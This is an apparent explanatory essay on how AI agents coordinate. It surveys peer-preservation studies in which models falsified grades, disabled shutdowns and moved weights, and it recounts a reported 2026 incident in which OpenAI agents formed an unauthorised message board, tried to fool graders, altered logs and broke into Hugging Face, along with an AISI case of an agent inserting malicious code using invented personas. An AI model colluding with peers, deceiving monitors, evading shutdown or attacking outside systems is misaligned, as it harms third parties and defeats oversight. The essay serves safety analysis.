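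It is also unclear which other agents a model treats as itself. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, placed models in a simulated economy where they earned credits and faced shutdown if they ran out. The researchers described another agent as having a copy of the whole conversation so far, and called it either the model's "continuation" or its "fork". The descriptions were otherwise identical. GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted its own shutdown if its continuation would get 10,000 extra credits, but almost never did so for a fork.

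Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to nearly every agent, whether or not they were copies of itself. The main exception was an agent that spent its spare credits on video games. Fable began to favour its copies only when the prompt said that the researchers would run the test many times and judge a model by its average credits. The same prompt made Sol more selfish.

Perrault and Wilder want to separate two motives for helping a copy that can look the same. An agent that helps because they share a goal should stop when their goals diverge, while one that cares about the copy itself should continue. This distinction could help explain why some OpenAI agents risked their own task for the group. These results can't settle which motive an agent has because, as the researchers stress, current models' behaviour changes dramatically with the framing.

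### Acting alike without recognising each other

Outside an experiment, a model may have to work out for itself that it is dealing with a copy. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked ten models whether they had written a given text. Always answering "no" would have been right 90% of the time, and most models did worse. When asked which of the ten had written a text, they did little better than chance.

Other results are mixed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models had some ability to recognise their own writing and tended to prefer it, and another that found no consistent ability. A network may also contain information that its answers don't reveal. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) found that a model's internal activity differed clearly between its own news summaries and human ones, though that comparison doesn't show whether the model could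 tell its own summaries from another model's.

Copies can act alike without recognising each other, though. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models and a group of people questions with many valid answers, such as naming a city. When matching earned a reward, two copies of a model gave the same answer 72% of the time, compared with 31% for two people. When differing earned a reward, copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. Telling the models that they faced an identical copy made little difference.

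The models often reasoned correctly that they should pick something obscure, but two copies that look for an obscure answer may choose the same one. They did better when they wrote a long list of answers and chose one at random.

Ballestero and colleagues use hiring to show how this can lead to worse results. Two firms use AI to screen the same applicants, half of whom are highly productive. If both AIs focus on CVs, they make the same misjudgements, and 69% of the people hired are highly productive. If one focuses on CVs and the other on application letters, the figure is 73%.

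Larger groups give copies more chances to find each other. *More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) gave copies a quiz for which each had only some of the answers. The rules forbade sharing answers, and copies could share them only by independently choosing the same page of a wiki. Averaged over five open models, copies obtained 17% of their missing answers this way in pairs and 56% in groups of 128. In the largest groups, the rate ranged from 13% to 93% across models. In a comparison of 14 models, the more capable ones did not collude more.

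### Protecting another model from shutdown

In spring 2026, computer scientists at Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz reported that models would act to keep other models running, a behavior they called peer-preservation. Their study, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In some scenarios a model graded another model's work, and in others it looked after files that included the other's weights. If it did the job faithfully, the other model would be shut down. Nobody asked it to prevent the shutdown, but it had information about how well the two had worked together before.

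All eight models sometimes protected their peer by giving it false grades, disabling its shutdown, behaving honestly only when they thought someone was watching, or moving its weights to safety. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports some of the highest rates. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a peer it had worked well with in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro moved a peer's weights in up to 97%. Gemini 3 Pro also disabled its own shutdown 31% of the time when it knew of a peer, compared with 1% otherwise. Claude Haiku 4.5 objected openly and refused to do the task.

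The researchers don't know why the models did this. They list as possible explanations role-play, imitation of training text, an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training, and a real motive to preserve others. The prompts may also be responsible. Google DeepMind had found that earlier cases of models scheming to save themselves depended largely on prompts that stressed the importance of the model's goal. Without that wording, the behaviour almost disappeared. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley research, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such wording, which answers the objection about goals. But a story in which a trusted colleague faces shutdown is itself a strong cue, and a model might respond by playing the loyal colleague.

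An independent replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, tested five of the models and found most trends in the same direction. The rates were less stable, and those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 percentage points. The original team also got different results when it tested that model again, possibly because Google had changed it.

The replication then replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. The four tested models protected the person about as much as they had protected the AI. This is good evidence against a special loyalty among AIs, at least in these scenarios. But false grades would still undermine the use of one model to monitor another, whatever the motive.

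### One trigger, many agents

Anderson argues that misalignment can be dangerous even if it appears only in a particular context, because whatever makes one instance of a model misaligned is likely to do the same to others. Many other arguments about catastrophic risk concern an AI with a lasting hidden goal that it pursues in every situation.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 instances of a model, and each has a 1% chance of misbehaving on a given day. If the failures are independent, about ten instances misbehave each day, and the chance that 100 do is negligible. If one trigger affects all of them, none misbehave on about 99 days out of 100, and all 1,000 misbehave on the other day. The average is ten a day in both cases, but only the shared trigger could realistically make a large group misbehave at once.

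Anderson describes two ways this could happen. Agents could pass a harmful idea to one another, as in the experiments on mind viruses. Or they could all come across the same planted backdoor, hidden association or persuasive idea in a shared environment, such as a company's main code repository or a popular website. The agents wouldn't need to have agreed on a plan or be waiting for a signal.

If Anderson is right, a developer can't show that a model is safe just by showing that it has no consistent goals across contexts. Testing more copies in the same context wouldn't help much, since all of them would pass if that context lacked the trigger. Anderson considers correlated failures less dangerous than deliberate scheming by coordinated agents, but he thinks AI companies underestimate these failures.

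Anthropic expects agents outside its experiments to behave less alike, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude. The experiments with copies support this. Agreement fell when Ballestero and colleagues paired different models or gave the models different personas. When Tan and colleagues mixed two models in a group, it colluded less than the weighted average for groups of each model alone, because the two models tended to choose different pages.

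Varied monitors would also help, and Anderson recommends taking them from a different model family. If a trigger makes an agent misbehave 1% of the time, a monitor that is a copy of the agent and fails on the same trigger will miss every case. A monitor from another family that independently misses 5% of those cases would cut the rate of unnoticed misbehavior from 1% to 0.05%.

Real monitors are unlikely to be fully independent. Kundu and colleagues cite research in which models from different companies made similar errors and were vulnerable to the same attacks. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, even different models matched each other more often than people did. Varied contexts also offer little protection if the trigger is in a part that agents share, such as a file that a thousand agents with different tasks all read. Agents probably vary least inside AI companies, where most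 are likely to run on the company's latest model and work on the same code.

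## OpenAI's training runs and the agents' message board of 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents inside OpenAI, nearly all running on the same model, found one another on an improvised message board. OpenAI had meant each to work alone on a test of hacking skills. About 700 of them later joined an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had told them to, and OpenAI partly attributes their readiness to work together to their training.

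Detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published a technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which summarises the report and quotes more of the agents' reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' messages and transcripts separately in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control.

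### Notes left during training

OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. Many of these had no internet access, but agents could install software from an internal package server that they all used. The server worked as a shared environment for agents, although nobody had designed it for that purpose.

On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach, though OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. The agent guessed that another agent might have the file and left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Its reasoning shows that it didn't expect an answer. The next day, other agents found notes like this, and over the following weeks they added their own requests and replies. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet, partly by using information that others had posted.

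OpenAI's staff had several chances to recognise the problem. One team saw an agent using the board in late May. On 27 June, security staff traced unusual activity to a test in which agents were exchanging messages through the server, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents crashed the server. The security team fixed the weaknesses it had found and rebuilt the server, which also wiped the board. According to OpenAI, the leaders of that response did not know the board existed or understand what the agents' messages meant.

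### A new board and an imaginary grader

OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July and launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. In this test, each agent gets a program with a known security flaw and must exploit it to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the agent got in. About 95% of the agents that became involved ran on an internal research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. Part of that training took place while the first board existed. The other 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol itself.

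On 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible because the flaw it had to exploit could never reveal the flag. It had noticed that other agents were using the same server, so it left a message asking them for ideas. One agent that joined in reasoned, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board." Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

It is hard to tell how much the model's training alongside the first board mattered here. According to Wijk and colleagues' reconstruction, the agent that founded the new board had been exploring the server for hours, looking for a way to cheat, before it realised that other agents might read what it wrote. It seems to have discovered this afresh, but training could still have made the idea more likely to occur to it without leaving any sign in its reasoning.

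Within an hour of the first message, another agent had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. This was enough for a perfect score, because OpenAI's grader checked only the flag. But the agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and believed that a grader would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. They spent the next few days trying to fool this nonexistent check, and groups of them tried to tamper with the programs they were supposed to attack, the records of their own actions and the grading itself.

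The agents turned to Hugging Face to look for records of earlier attempts at the test, which might reveal how the grader worked. On 10 July, one agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, and posted them on the board. The next day, agents used these credentials, along with security flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to break in. They ran code on 41 of the company's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at the same moment, probably because something outside their control shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

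OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to its own agents until 20 July. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Agents running on a different internal model had regained control of the package server by using material that earlier agents had left there. They could build on the earlier agents' work without interacting with them or running on the same model.

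### From an official tool to unofficial channels

OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning from past training runs to find out where this behaviour came from. Its explanation has four steps:

1. OpenAI trained its models to work in teams of agents and subagents that exchange messages through an official collaboration tool.
2. In training tasks without the tool, an agent would occasionally leave a note in a shared place, often as a reminder to itself or to test how something worked.
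3. Other agents found the note, realised that they weren't alone and began trading information. A typical message might give the answer to question 12 and ask for the answer to question 19.
4. Training then reinforced this behaviour.

OpenAI believes that the agents learned from the official tool that working with other agents was useful, and then worked together where nobody had given them permission.

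If agents are rewarded for individual success, it is easier to explain why they read notes than why they write them. An agent that copies another's answer completes its own task and gets the reward, but the agent that supplied the answer gains nothing unless it receives something useful in return. A shared reward in team training would reinforce both reading and writing. The agents on the July board shared freely, which fits OpenAI's idea that they were carrying over habits from official teamwork. But this argument depends on how OpenAI rewarded its teams, and the company has kept some details of the model's training secret.

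In one of the training runs behind the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant while its more serious forms, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. For example, if 1% of attempts at a task involve unauthorised messages throughout training, but the share of those messages that pass on data rises from 5% to 50%, serious cases increase tenfold, from 0.05% to 0.5% of attempts. Monitoring only the total would not reveal this increase.

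Training also rewarded other ways around a blocked task. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and got a high reward. Another had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the site had no setting for this. The agent was also rewarded after it took control of the machine and changed the time. In at least one training run, agents probed their surroundings in forbidden ways more often as training went on.

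OpenAI's explanation is plausible and specific, but its evidence is a pattern found afterwards in the agents' reasoning. The company did not report training a second model without the collaboration tool to see whether the behaviour still appeared. Anthropic came closer to such a test when it left business training out of Opus 4.8. Wijk and colleagues did not check OpenAI's explanation either, because their investigation did not cover the behaviour's origin in training.

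### Impossible tasks and long reasoning

The founder of the July board was typical in having a task that it couldn't solve. None of OpenAI's models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

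(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Whether OpenAI's models solved a task doesn't show whether it can be solved through the intended flaw. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited that way, which is more than the 22% that the models never solved. The figures may differ because OpenAI's grader accepts a correct flag however the agent got it.

Agents that had more time to reason were also more likely to use the board. This could happen even if long reasoning had no effect on an agent's willingness to break rules. If an agent has a probability p of finding the board at each step, its chance of finding it within n steps is

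1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.1%, that chance is about 10% after 100 steps and 63% after 1,000. OpenAI also reports that some agents used riskier methods as they reasoned for longer, so the number of steps may not be the whole explanation. The company had trained the research model to be persistent, and its agents rarely gave up on a task.

### A coordinator, rules and recruits

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent introduced itself. It had the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes on what the group had learned, and the newcomer became the main coordinator. "We should build [a way to delegate], not own everything," it reasoned. While it was active, it sent about 10% of the assignments on the board. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had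 received work traceable to the coordinator.

The agents also developed rules for things they shared. An agent could be the "owner" of a file, tell others to HOLD, or VETO a plan. In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner didn't respond. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write there. The teammate checked how long another agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it. But the rules often failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then went ahead, and some agents ignored requests to pause.

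Some conventions spread by imitation. The first agent to set up a personal mailbox never received a message in it. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and told others how to use its mailbox. Another agent then copied a mailbox of this kind, and the copy eventually held 124 entries. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, agents began to sign important messages cryptographically. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

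Ngo had imagined agents learning to form coalitions over a long life in a simulated world. OpenAI's agents had already learned from human text what managers, owners and vetoes are, and they built a rough organisation within days.

Several of the group's experiments could help only other agents. An agent stops running after it submits its answer, so it can't use information from the grading that follows. Some agents still arranged for that information to reach the board after they stopped. Others tried things that might crash their own run. One announced a risky test and never came back, and the rest warned one another not to repeat it.

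The coordinator appointed recruiters to find volunteers, often agents with little budget left, for such experiments. One recruiter told a reluctant agent that the agent's task was already lost and that the experiment's result would save "hundreds". The agent's gut feeling was against throwing away its remaining budget, but it reasoned that "continuity and fairness says go" and appears to have agreed.

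These sacrifices were often smaller than they seem. Many volunteers had already seen a flag they weren't supposed to see, and expected the imagined grader to fail them whatever they did. The agent that first proposed reporting on the grading cancelled its attempt minutes before submitting, because it thought the risk to its task was too high.

The agents gave different reasons for helping. Some called their help altruistic, while one wrote, "We should obey collective." Perrault and Wilder distinguish between sharing a goal with a copy and caring about the copy itself, but that distinction is hard to apply here. Nearly all the agents were copies, and nearly all were trying to get past the same grader, so either motive would have produced much the same behaviour.

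### What the agents wrote

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face during the hour when the most agents joined, allowing several reasons for each agent.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the grader or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To gain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
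| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Because another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the program it had to attack | 25 |
| To help its peers or the group | 21 |

The accounts differ somewhat on the agents' main motive. OpenAI emphasises the search for solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mostly trying to understand the grader. The same AI model classified understanding the grader as the main motive of about 60 of the 100, and finding solutions or records as the main motive of about 30. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications in detail. Many agents were trying to do both, and the records they were looking for could have served either purpose.

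The agents wrote openly about deceiving the grader. In at least 20% of the transcripts, they were clearly interested in altering the record of what they had done, and about 7% contain altered entries, all of which appear to be small tests. The agents seemed much less interested in hiding anything from people, though they did write about getting past automated security checks, and some wrote harmless-looking descriptions for harmful changes to Hugging Face's code.

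They also knew that the attack was outside their task. One agent admitted this but wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another decided at first that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real systems. Then a peer with no more right to authorise the attack than it had posted GO with a six-minute deadline. The agent treated this as permission, writing, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!"

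Two agents that were already using systems they had no right to use still observed some limits. One had gained access to an email account and asked the others whether it could write to the owner of a private dataset. The second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first complied.

A few agents refused altogether. "Clearly unethical. We won't," one wrote after reading about the attack on the board. According to OpenAI, some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Anderson, working from an earlier OpenAI conference talk, had written that there was no evidence of any agent trying to report or stop the group. The claim about reporting still holds. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered telling a person and found between three and six, none of which did so. One agent thought that reporting exposed credentials was not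 its task, and another saw no user it could notify. Some raised the alarm on the message board instead, treating the other agents as the authority.

### Did the group make its members worse?

The board may have changed the agents that joined it, or it may have attracted agents that were already misbehaving. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. Only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents found it. Other agents on the board could then have given them an excuse to do what they were already inclined to do.

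This probably explains much about which agents joined, but it doesn't fully explain what they did next. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part in it. Only about 20% were involved before one agent showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds then dropped other projects within hours. An agent that is willing to cheat on a test won't necessarily break into another company on its own initiative. In the case of the agent that waited for GO, one agent clearly overcame another's reluctance. However, the 90% figure leaves out agents that saw the board and left, so it exaggerates how hard the group was to resist.

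A better test would give two sets of agents the same impossible tasks and let only one set see the board. If both attacked outside systems equally often, the group would have done little to make agents more willing to attack, though it might still have made them more able to. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved some things that even a long-running agent of similar skill probably couldn't have done alone. But the group never found a general way past the grader it imagined.

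Anderson also predicts that groups like this will tend to have more ambitious goals than the average agent, because an agent with an ambitious goal is more likely to get stuck and so has more reason to look for help. If developers keep shutting such groups down, the survivors will be those with the most persistent goals. He admits that this case is mixed evidence, since the agents looked for help when they were stuck, as he would expect, but their goal was still only to pass a test.

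### How far to trust the accounts

The agents ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products have. The company had switched off filters that block dangerous hacking requests to measure the models' full ability. The agents also ran without the usual instructions to stay within bounds and without the second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI later found that agents could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when they had the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses.

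That is a large improvement, but a company running tens of thousands of agents may need more. If one agent in 1,000 would start something like this, about 30 out of 30,000 would. A hundredfold reduction lowers the expected number to 0.3, leaving about a one in four chance that at least one agent does. One could be enough, since the founder brought in dozens of others with a single message.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. The two sides agreed in advance on seven questions, which did not include how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's response was adequate. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say the redactions hid nothing important to their conclusions,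 except where noted.

Their understanding changed a good deal as they got more data, going from about 80 transcripts to about 1,300. They learned only on the third visit that agents had altered some of their own records. By then they had a little over 90% of the board's activity, so the counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable.

Their descriptions of motives are less certain. The investigators couldn't question the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. They also had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to read the transcripts. It made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They couldn't rule out that it had misled them deliberately.

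The two accounts are also hard to reconcile on whether the tampering affected the records that investigators have to rely on. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors use, but Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them.

### Mythos 5 and the accounts left on GitHub

A smaller case became public in August. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran 122 hacking tests on seven models, and in 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

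Most of the actions came from a single line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent. In the most serious case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. An agent also left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It explained how to use the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them.

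AISI's agents, like OpenAI's, were supposed to work separately but found one another through something they could all access. But AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so they did not escape from anything. Nothing in AISI's report was as large or as organised as OpenAI's message board.

Errors in some of AISI's prompts led agents to believe that there was no legitimate solution, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so an impossible task isn't the only possible trigger. AISI is not certain when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and it says that 10 runs under unusual conditions can't show how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

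### What OpenAI changed

By the end of August, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release and resumed some of its research under new controls. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI had also removed the shared package server from its research sandboxes and begun isolating them more strictly from the internet and its other systems.

OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of the chain of thought in all training and testing where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. It had already monitored many training runs this way, but not the tests in which the July board appeared. A severe alert summons staff at any hour, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI says this system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents broke into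 Hugging Face. That is believable because the agents wrote so openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had improved the monitor by studying this incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how well it would catch something new.

OpenAI is also building training tasks that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions, including those from other agents, and to keep to their original task when they encounter persuasive peers or exposed passwords. It is making more use of graders that reward an agent for recognising a broken task and asking for help or stopping.

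The last of these changes addresses the problem that the agents faced in May and July. On an impossible task, an honest agent used to earn nothing, so any chance of cheating successfully was worth more than stopping. If a successful cheat earns 1 and succeeds with probability c, and a correct report of a broken task earns b, then reporting pays better only if

b > c

Setting b high makes reporting more attractive than cheating, but it could also encourage agents to give up on tasks that are merely difficult. OpenAI can prevent this by rewarding only correct reports, but then it has to know which tasks are broken. That is hard to know for the 198 tasks that no model had solved.
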